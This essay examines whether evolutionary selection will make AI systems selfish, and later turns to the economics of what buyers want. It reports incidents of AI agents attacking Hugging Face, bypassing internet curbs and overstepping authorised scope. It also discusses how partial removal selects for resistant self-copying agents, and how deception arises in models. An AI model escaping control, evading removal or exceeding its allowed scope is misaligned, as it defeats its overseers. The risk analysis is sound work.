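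This answer shows that having many selectors does not make selection blind, but having many may still be unsafe because only one has to give up control. Suppose that each of 1,000 groups has a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing a self-copying system in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Boudry himself finds it plausible that such a release will happen sooner or later, by accident or malice.

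Selection also continues after a model's release. The *PNAS* authors note that even if a company selects for docility, platforms that build on its model may select for whatever holds users' attention or evades filters, and attackers may select for skill at causing damage. An invented example shows how this can undo the company's efforts:

1. A developer tests 100 docile variants of a model and 100 manipulative ones. It releases 90 of the docile variants and only 30 of the manipulative ones.
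2. Users make two copies of each docile variant and ten copies of each manipulative one, because the manipulative ones hold their customers' attention better.
3. There are now 180 docile copies and 300 manipulative ones, although the developer's tests favoured docility by three to one.

Boudry accepts that later users may select for harmful traits, but replies that this is still breeding by people who want those traits, and that the harm comes from human motives such as profit, as it does with cigarettes. This reply preserves the distinction between breeding and blind selection but makes it much less reassuring. People manipulated by an AI system are no better off if someone selected it for that purpose. The distinction still matters for policy, because a government can fine or prosecute a company but cannot deter a process that nobody runs.

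Another of their objections is that developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans control animals. Boudry answers that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than they used to be. He thinks AI would acquire such a desire only if people programmed it directly or if it went through thousands of generations of blind selection.

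That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition, but chess programs are a weak test because no move on the board can stop a person from closing the program. An agent that writes code and uses the internet can do much more. A system with no desire to escape could also become harder to control because people could no longer check its work. Müller and colleagues add, in their reply to Boudry, that usefulness trades off against controllability. For example, an agent that asks permission before every step is easier to supervise but slower, and many customers would pay more for a faster one.

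The two sides also disagree about deceptive behaviour in existing models. Boudry attributes most of it to their training text. A model will continue a story about a rogue AI as readily as a love story, and if it behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that deception requires a stake in the outcome. A moth's genes spread if its deceptive markings fool predators, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

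That last claim is too strong. If a model's bluffing or flattery keeps customers paying, its developer will run more copies of it and may reuse the training that produced the behaviour. Retraining may outweigh this effect, but only for deception that the developer recognises. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training.

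They also invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts consider the collapse of society possible. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames the ban on Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. But he accepts that truly irreversible catastrophes may call for a stricter rule.

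Boudry and the three scientists agree on the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the scientists go further and recommend that humans keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a model's weights.

### Safety promises in 2026

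Hendrycks bases his claim that competition has eroded safety mainly on the history of AI methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned or expected, including some dangerous ones. With each change, people understood less about how the systems worked.

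The trend is real, but it does not show how much of the change was due to competition. The newer methods could do things the older ones could not, and university researchers with nothing to sell adopted them too. Decisions that AI companies made in 2026 are a more direct test.

A change in Anthropic's safety policy supports Hendrycks's argument. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes the decision to pause depend on how close rivals are, which is the kind of pressure Hendrycks described. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary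 promise when keeping it might mean falling behind, though not that Anthropic's models became less safe.

OpenAI's decisions are evidence against this argument. In July it found that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,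 which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

In evolutionary terms, OpenAI acted as a breeder, rejecting a variant for a trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favour, even though its rivals were still releasing models. But the shelved model's lineage could continue, since OpenAI can reuse its data, code and training methods. The company also acted after its agents had caused trouble outside the laboratory, so its decisions are better evidence of how it responds to visible failures than of whether competition had made such failures more likely. By early October, the September pause had lasted about two weeks, too short a time to tell whether customers would leave for rivals, or whether OpenAI would maintain the pause if they did.

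Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who is more optimistic and argues that competition is improving alignment, the fit between what AI systems do and what people intend. He says models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and that pressure to release new ones has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. These incentives make commercial sense, since few businesses want an agent that ignores instructions.

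But better scores do not necessarily mean less danger, because the models have also become more capable. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. Rivalry could improve alignment, as Rinehart argues, and still lead people to give AI systems more autonomy than their alignment justifies, as Hendrycks argues.

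### Which premises survive

Lewontin's conditions do hold for AI, as Hendrycks, Boudry and the *PNAS* paper all agree. Zador and LeCun were therefore wrong to treat natural selection, in the minimal sense, as limited to living things. But they can still argue that AI systems have not undergone the blind selection that gave animals their drives, so we have no evolutionary reason to assume that today's systems share those drives.

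Competition does tend to weaken safety, as the argument assumes. Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence for this, although OpenAI's decisions show that a company can still hold back a model when the danger is plain enough. Hendrycks has good reason to say that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. His claim that it already accounts for nearly all industrial development is true only in the minimal sense, which implies nothing about whether AI systems will be selfish.

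The premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour is not true in general, because breeders have selected for obedience as well as aggression. It holds much better for selection that nobody directs. As long as people control the copying of AI systems, Hendrycks's premises support only the more modest conclusion that competition favours whatever is profitable, including behaviour that harms people if customers don't notice it and governments don't punish it. To conclude that AI systems will resist human control, one would have to show either that people are likely to lose control of copying or that training can give a system aims of its own.

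## Software that spreads without being wanted

Some programs have been copying themselves outside human control for decades. A computer worm spreads from one machine to the next without the owners asking for it. Its author may have wanted it to spread, but once released, it keeps copying itself whether or not anyone wants it to. Under market selection, by contrast, a product stops spreading when everyone stops wanting it. Even Internet Explorer, which reached many people who had not asked for it, spread to them only as long as Microsoft wanted to distribute it.

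Most unwanted software copies itself without evolving much. The clearest case of blind selection among programs comes from an experiment that stayed contained.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, complained that biologists had only one example of life to study, the life on earth. In the early 1990s he built a second example, a simulated computer called Tierra, which worked as follows:

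1. Ray put a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, into a block of memory. The program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free space of the same size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts again.
2. A "slicer" gives each program a turn on the processor.
3. Now and then Tierra flips a bit at random, so that some copies differ from their parents.
4. When memory is nearly full, a "reaper" removes programs, usually the oldest or those that have made the most errors.

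Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper "the creatures would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. He wrote these rules but never chose which programs to copy, so the selection was blind. He could still switch the whole system off, which shows that a person can contain a population without controlling its reproduction.

Parasites soon appeared, although Ray had not designed any. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions do nothing when they run. Groups of four of these instructions label places in the program, such as its end or the start of its copying routine. A single mutation could turn a label in the middle into the label for the end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and made a copy that lacked the copying routine.

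Such a copy could not reproduce on its own. But a program in Tierra searches nearby memory for the label it needs, and Ray's rules let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. The short program used its neighbour's copying routine and multiplied faster than the neighbour because it had less to copy.

Parasites could not take over completely, since they needed hosts. Hosts that resisted them became common, followed by hyperparasites, which used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved later, as did cheats that exploited the groups. Selection also favored efficiency. In one run, a program of 22 instructions evolved that needed no host and copied itself nearly six times as fast as the ancestor.

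### Worms and viruses

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. It entered Unix machines by guessing passwords and by exploiting faults in network programs, including one made possible by C's lack of checks on whether data fits in memory. The worm could check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a positive result, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

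Morris thought of the one-in-seven rule in advance, so it didn't have to arise through trial and error in a population of worms. Selection might have produced a similar rule, because the rule got the worm past a defence.

Later worms spread much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) found that Slammer at first doubled in number every 8.5 seconds and reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Every copy was identical to the first, so there were no variants for selection to favor.

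Worms also compete. In 2004 some versions of a worm called Netsky deleted two rivals, Bagle and Mydoom, from the machines they infected. But people wrote each new version, and after German police arrested Netsky's author that May, almost no new ones appeared, though existing copies kept spreading for years. In terms of the Price equation, selection among worms was largely blind, because the owners of infected machines did not choose which worms to copy, but people did almost all the redesign. Worms are therefore a marginal case of evolution, since the source of their variation is closer to that of car models than to that of bacteria.

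Some computer viruses are partial exceptions. Boudry mentions viruses that change their own code to evade antivirus software. Most of these change only how the code looks, so the copies become harder to recognise but gain no new abilities. In the 1990s, viruses written in Microsoft Word's macro language sometimes changed through copying errors, and two in the same document could exchange parts. Nobody wrote these variations, though most random errors in a program just break it.

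### The ecosystem scenario

An AI system that spread as freely as a worm and varied without planning, as programs in Tierra did, would fit the ecosystem scenario that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe in their April paper in *PNAS*. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they claim that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

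Tierra supports the part about cheating and parasitism, but Ray's rules made theft easy by letting programs run each other's code. Avida, a later platform, kept programs in protected memory and rewarded them for logic tasks. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that Avida also produced conflict, along with adaptation and growing complexity. So the danger does not depend entirely on Ray's rules, but the rules do affect which kinds of selfishness succeed, as Miller and Drexler argued about markets.

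AI systems could evolve in this way only if several conditions held, the first being that they replicate themselves. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out that in most experiments that evolve neural networks, a separate algorithm copies the networks and adds the mutations. Current language models don't reproduce independently either. The biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes them as systems that persist and change through retraining. A self-sustaining lineage would have to obtain and keep computing power without anyone's approval. It would still depend on people to generate electricity and replace broken chips, much as Butler's machines did. The Brighter Side of News reports that the *PNAS* paper treats self-maintenance as a threshold that AI has not yet crossed.

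Heredity is easier, because an exact copy of a model's weights inherits everything in them. But an agent that learns something useful while it works passes it on only if it saves what it learned in a form its copies receive, such as a prompt, a stored memory, a piece of code or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that alters a model's behaviour).

Exact copying supplies no variation, so the system would also have to change its copies or itself. AI could differ most from worms here, because an agent that can program could write its own new versions instead of waiting for a human author. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks adds that such an agent might incorporate useful code it finds on the internet, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

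Cancer shows how a lineage can escape from within a system that normally controls it. The body regulates when its cells divide, and a tumour grows from cells that evade this regulation. Most tumours die with their host. Rainey describes a few that became transmissible, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, and these have evolved as independent lineages over many generations. An AI agent that escaped its developer's controls but could not establish itself on new hardware would be more like an ordinary tumour than a transmissible one.

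### Why partial eradication breeds resistance

If such a lineage got loose, efforts to remove it could select for versions that are harder to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to the way bacteria and pests evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 ordinary copies of an agent and 10 resistant ones run on other people's computers. Each sweep by security software removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the resistant ones. Every survivor then makes four copies of itself before the next sweep.

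| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 45 | 5,045 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 203 | 2,703 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 2,161 |
| 4 | 625 | 4,101 | 4,726 |

The total number of copies falls for three sweeps, so the defenders would probably think they were winning. By the fourth sweep, most of the copies are resistant and the total has more than doubled.

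Boudry quotes the *PNAS* paper's claim that attempted control will select for the ability to circumvent it "unless 100% efficient". The claim is broadly right about the direction of selection, but control can succeed without being perfect. If each sweep removed 85% of the resistant copies and the survivors multiplied fivefold before the next sweep, every 100 copies would become 15 and then 75, so even the most resistant variant would die out. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease eradicated so far.

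Resistance also requires heritable differences. Slammer's copies were all alike, so administrators who removed some of them could not favor a more resistant version. An agent that rewrote itself would give selection much more variation to act on.

### Where the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs

Müller and colleagues' main example of a move towards the ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, each a program built around a language model. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, has the parent rewrite its own code, tests the result and adds working versions to the archive. The tests are SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the machine, reported in 2025 that its best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

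Boudry puts the machine on the breeder side because people chose the tests, and the machine's design supports his view. A human-written program picks the parents, partly by their scores, and the agents cannot change it. They also cannot obtain their own computers, so the lineage ends when the researchers stop the run.

Some features do make it less like ordinary breeding. The machine favours parents that have had few offspring, and it keeps low-scoring agents in case they lead to better ones later. More importantly, the agents write the variations themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a further step in which an agent also decides how extensively to search for improvements. It traces the idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves.

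However, agents can control how their descendants vary without controlling which ones reproduce. If merino sheep had somehow designed their own lambs, their owners would still have been breeders as long as people decided which lambs to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine would resemble an ecosystem more than a breeding program if its agents had to earn the computing power for their descendants, or if they could change the program that picks the parents.

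### How close is it?

In a July 2026 letter in *PNAS*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought the scientists had overstated how close it was. The scientists replied on 2 July with the precautionary argument and three points about timing.

The first was that Hendrycks had a similar intuition to Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions. This is fairly weak evidence, because the *PNAS* paper draws on Hendrycks's work, so the two judgments may not be independent, and neither man has a record of forecasting an event like this one.

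Müller and colleagues also point out that some AI systems have copied themselves in tests. They accept that this did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They are right that a lineage can begin with a single successful copy. To survive, though, the lineage has to keep making copies faster than people remove them, which is harder on an internet full of defenders than in a test.

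The third point was that models' abilities are improving at an alarming rate. It bears directly on Boudry's best argument, which is against the comparison with Covid-19. The April paper had asked whether AI was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that blind selection had shaped the coronavirus's lineage for infectiousness over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. The scientists said that he had misread them. They meant only that people had known beforehand the routes by which new animal-borne diseases could arise, and could have regulated them more strictly. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all those routes, or that regulation could have done more than lower the risk.

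His contrast with the virus is sound biology, but it may not offer much reassurance about AI. A virus could only become infectious through long selection, but an AI agent can learn to break into computers during training, because its developer wants it to find security flaws, and it would keep that skill if it escaped. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the line between domesticated and feral had already collapsed. The attack shows that agents can get out of an enclosure, but it is much weaker evidence about reproduction, since an agent can escape without producing a line of descendants.

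Boudry also thinks the world could survive feral AI. Virus writers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without a real catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. The history of malware is encouraging, but both the virus writers and the defenders were human, so neither side could speed up very much. Parasites may also be the wrong precedent. They tend to spare their hosts partly because they need them, whereas the cyanobacteria that first filled the air with oxygen did not need the organisms they poisoned, according to the *PNAS* paper. Feral AI would need people for as long as people ran the power stations.

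Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the dispute easier to settle. In a letter that appeared eight days after the scientists' reply, they argued that regulators cannot enforce a distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings unless they can measure it. They want assessors to check an AI system for five properties:

1. It can create copies or new instances of itself without human help.
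2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions.
3. It can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, user engagement or success in the market.
5. It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar channels.

They also propose that developers record each system's lineage and that release depend on limits such as "no autonomous cloud acquisition". They illustrate the urgency with Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

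The list is clearly better than arguing from intuition. But many commercial agents already have every property except the first, so the list relies mostly on that one to tell agents apart. Most of the proposed limits are also prohibitions rather than measurements. One possible measure is the average number of working copies that each copy makes, without human approval, before someone removes it. A lineage grows if this average is above one and dies out if it is below one, the same threshold epidemiologists use for diseases.

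### Personas that users pass on

Some chatbot personas are harder to classify as wanted or unwanted, because people copy them willingly but possibly under the personas' influence. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, after looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands. She found a recurring pattern, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o from about April 2025. A chatbot would take on a named character that claimed to have awakened and often wrote about spirals and recursion. The user would grow attached to it and post its writings online, including "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

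Lopez calls the personas parasitic because their writing leads users to help them spread. By the reproduction test they are domesticated, since one person decides to post each seed and another decides to try it. But people can copy something without wanting it much. Chain letters promise luck to people who pass them on and threaten misfortune to those who don't. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma reconstructed a family tree of 33 versions of one letter from the changes that accumulated as people copied it, and probably few of those people sent it on because they enjoyed it.

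Demand clearly plays a part with personas, because users return to them day after day. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers. Contagion would mean that seeds also spread because of how well they get people to share them, apart from how much people like the persona. If that happens, seeds that include a call to share them should become more common than equally appealing seeds without one.

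Lopez's survey cannot test this. Similar personas could also appear without any contact between users, because the users all talk to the same model. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two copies of its model Claude, left to talk to each other, often drifted into spiritual themes that no user had passed on to them.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose that 100 users a month develop a persona on their own, that half of all persona users lose interest each month, and that each user's posts bring in r new users a month. The number of users then settles at 100/(0.5 − r), which is 200 with no contagion (r = 0), 250 if r is 0.1, and 1,000 if r is 0.4. Someone who saw only the posts could not tell which case it was, because people post seeds in all three, whether or not the seeds work.

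The evidence also has other weaknesses. People who post about a persona are more likely to promote it than people who keep it private, so a search of Reddit will exaggerate how often personas lead to promotion. Lopez did not know how many people used GPT-4o without anything similar happening, and she relied largely on her own reading of the accounts. Her post is good evidence that the pattern exists and that some users try to spread personas, but it does not show that seeds draw in many people or that those people then recruit others, which a lineage would require.

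Researchers could test seeds by giving them to some fresh chatbots and giving others similar texts without the appeal to share, then comparing how often a persona appears and encourages the user to pass the text on. Even a very infectious seed would be only a prompt for a model that a company runs, and it may stop working when the company changes the model.

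## The difference between what people buy and what they want

People may forward a chain letter without wanting it to exist. Paying for something looks like better evidence of wanting it, because the buyer gives up whatever else the money could have bought. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the definition of "want", and economists and philosophers have used at least three.

### Three definitions of a want

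In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying choices without assuming anything about the chooser's mind. In his approach, now called revealed preference, a shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee reveals that she prefers tea. She only has to be consistent, so she should not pick coffee the next day if nothing has changed. Earlier economists had derived choices from satisfaction. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as just a formal way of representing it. If wants are only preferences in this sense, people cannot consistently buy things they don't want.

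A second definition allows for mistakes by defining a want as what a person would choose for themselves if they were informed and had reflected on the choice. Someone with a cold may ask for an antibiotic, but they don't want it in this sense if they would decline it after learning that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Critics doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would choose on reflection. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2015) argues that economists who try to remove errors from people's preferences treat each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The paper finds this view problematic as both psychology and philosophy. A diner who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter may have no settled preference for reflection to uncover.

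The third definition of what people want is whatever makes their lives go better, even if they would not choose it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is pleasure, the fulfilment of desires or a list of goods such as health and friendship. A mountaineer who knows the risks may choose, after long thought, a climb that is likely to leave her disabled. She wants the climb under the second definition, but perhaps not under the third, because it may make her life worse.

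Informed choice is the most useful of these for judging a market, because it lets an outsider identify buyers' mistakes about a product without overruling their values. It works best for large, lasting mistakes and helps little with choices like the one between cake and fruit.

### Sen's rational fool

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked the habit of inferring what people want directly from what they choose. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which he says that economists give each person one preference ordering and assume that it reflects the person's interests, represents their welfare, sums up their idea of what should be done and describes their actual choices. Sen wrote that a person who never chooses inconsistently may count as rational, but that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

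Sen illustrated the problem with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one if he had chosen first. His friend replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small apple. By revealed preference, the friend is right. But the first boy would probably have taken the small apple out of good manners, not because he liked it better. Sen called this commitment, meaning a choice that a person makes even though it lowers their own welfare. He distinguished it from sympathy, in which a person feels better off because someone else is.

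He suggested replacing the single ordering with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes ranks a non-smoker's preferences above her own, but her purchases show only the craving.

We need an argument to infer that someone wanted a product from the fact that she bought it. For many products there is a good one, and nothing above shows that purchases are usually a misleading guide to what people want.

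### Why purchases are often a good guide

Buyers know things about their own lives that nobody else does. A reviewer may know which laptop breaks down least, but not that a particular buyer carries hers up four flights of stairs. Buyers also pay for their choices. People can tell a survey they would love a new feature without giving anything up, but someone who pays $20 a month for it has to do without something else. Most buyers can also leave, and a customer who renews a subscription has usually tried the product, so the renewal is better evidence of what they want than the first payment.

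Anyone who rejects purchases as evidence of what people want also needs other evidence, which may well be worse. They therefore have to identify something specific that makes people's purchases differ from what they want, and show that it affects the product in question.

### Buyers with unequal budgets

Suppose a software company has time to build only one of two features. One buyer would pay $1,000 for feature X, while 500 people would pay $1 each for feature Y. The company would earn twice as much from X, so it builds X.

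The single buyer doesn't necessarily want X more than each of the others wants Y. If he earns $500,000 a year and each of them lives on $500, everyone is offering 0.2% of their annual income. By that measure, all 501 people want their choice equally strongly, and 500 of them want Y.

Eflornithine can cure late-stage sleeping sickness, but its manufacturer stopped making it for this purpose in the 1990s because most of the patients lived in poor parts of rural Africa. In 2000, a cream containing the same substance went on sale in the United States to slow the growth of women's facial hair. The manufacturer agreed to supply the medicine again in 2001, after Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for it. Purchases of the cream presumably reflected what its buyers wanted, but what the patients wanted had little effect on sales.

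### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

1. At a price of $10,000, every owner would sell. The average car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000.
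2. If the price falls to $7,500, owners of better cars withdraw them. The average car still on offer is worth $5,625 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.
3. Each further fall in price drives out the best remaining cars, until nobody trades at all.

If every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, buyers and sellers both want good cars to change hands. But a seller cannot charge for quality that the buyer can't see.

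Real markets rarely collapse like this, because sellers offer warranties and protect their brands, and buyers pay mechanics to inspect cars. In 1982, the economist Eric Bond tested the theory on pickup trucks and found that those bought second-hand needed no more major repairs than similar trucks still with their first owners.

Warranties and inspections help less when customers can't judge a product's quality even after using it. Economists call such products credence goods, because customers have to take their quality on trust. A driver whose car runs well after a $600 repair doesn't know whether the car needed it.

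Much advice belongs in this category. Imagine two chatbots that answer tax questions. Chatbot A gets 2% of answers wrong and chatbot B gets 10% wrong, and each user asks 20 questions a year. If users recognised every error, about 33% of A's users and 88% of B's would see at least one in the first year. If they recognised only one error in ten, the figures would be about 4% and 18%. If everyone who noticed an error left, the gap between the shares of users that A and B lost that year would be 55 percentage points in the first case but only 14 in the second, so a modest price cut could make up for B's errors. A would still benefit from being more accurate, but by much less than its users would think the accuracy was worth if they knew about the errors.

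### Using more than one meant to

A buyer can know exactly what a product is like and still use it more than she wants to. Economists usually define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something now increases later use, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for both in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

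To test for habit formation, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app. A change took effect only the next day, and in most cases a user who reached a limit could not override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

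The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results. It implies that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because overuse forms habits that lead to more overuse. It depends on the model's assumptions, such as how fast habits fade.

Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

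People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of how much a single platform benefits consumers range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People who cut their use reported somewhat better concentration, but the changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

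The participants had volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys guided them in setting limits, so an unprompted feature would probably have had less effect. The experiment also ran early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although people's feelings about their phone use seem to have changed little from the year before. These limitations cast less doubt on the finding that people will pay to restrict themselves. That finding also answers part of the objection to informed choice. Participants said how much time they wanted to spend and then gave up money for help in keeping to it, so the researchers did not have to guess what a hidden rational self would prefer.

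Markets can provide such help, and developers already offer apps that block other apps. But a social media company that relies on advertising earns more when people spend longer on its platform, so it has little reason to make its usage limits hard to override.

### Why more engagement can mean less value

Even a company that cared only about its users could make this mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

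In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
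- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight to the next one without thinking.

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the visit continues only for as long as the impulsive self keeps going. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. So

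value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table shows an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| p | Average items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

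As p rises from 0 to 0.9, visits nearly double in length and lose nine tenths of their value. Visits are longest when p is about 0.91, where their value reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest visits always have zero value when the platform changes only p. The platform's managers would see engagement climb steadily until users suddenly quit.

The length of visits alone would not reveal the problem. If p stayed at 0 and better content raised q to about 0.947, visits would also last 19 items on average, but their value would be 19 instead of 1. A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of happier users would count both changes as equal improvements.

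Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that is both harder to put down and more enjoyable. Its value to users can rise with engagement for a while before falling, so a platform doesn't necessarily help users by making its content dull.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which someone who values spontaneity might dispute. It is probably too optimistic in assuming that users know how much a visit will be worth to them, and so never keep returning to something that makes them worse off on average. Participants in the phone experiment underestimated their future use by about 4%, and the model also leaves out habit formation.

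How a company charges affects how closely its product matches what users want. If users in the model paid per visit, a seller could charge at most what the visit was worth to them, so it would earn the most by keeping p at 0. A seller paid for each item viewed would raise p until users were about to leave. Subscription revenue therefore tracks what people want more closely than viewing time does, as long as they correctly judge what they will get from the subscription.

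### Products that people use because others do

Some users may instead stay on a platform because their friends are there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They designed the payments so that students had no reason to overstate or understate the amount. They then asked again, varying what everybody else would do.

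| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Asks for $55 | Asks for $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to leave for pay | Asks for $39 | Asks for $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A market researcher who asked only the question in the top row would conclude that students greatly value TikTok. But the same students would on average pay for it to disappear from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a simple relation:

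value of using the product = value of the product's existence − value of being left out

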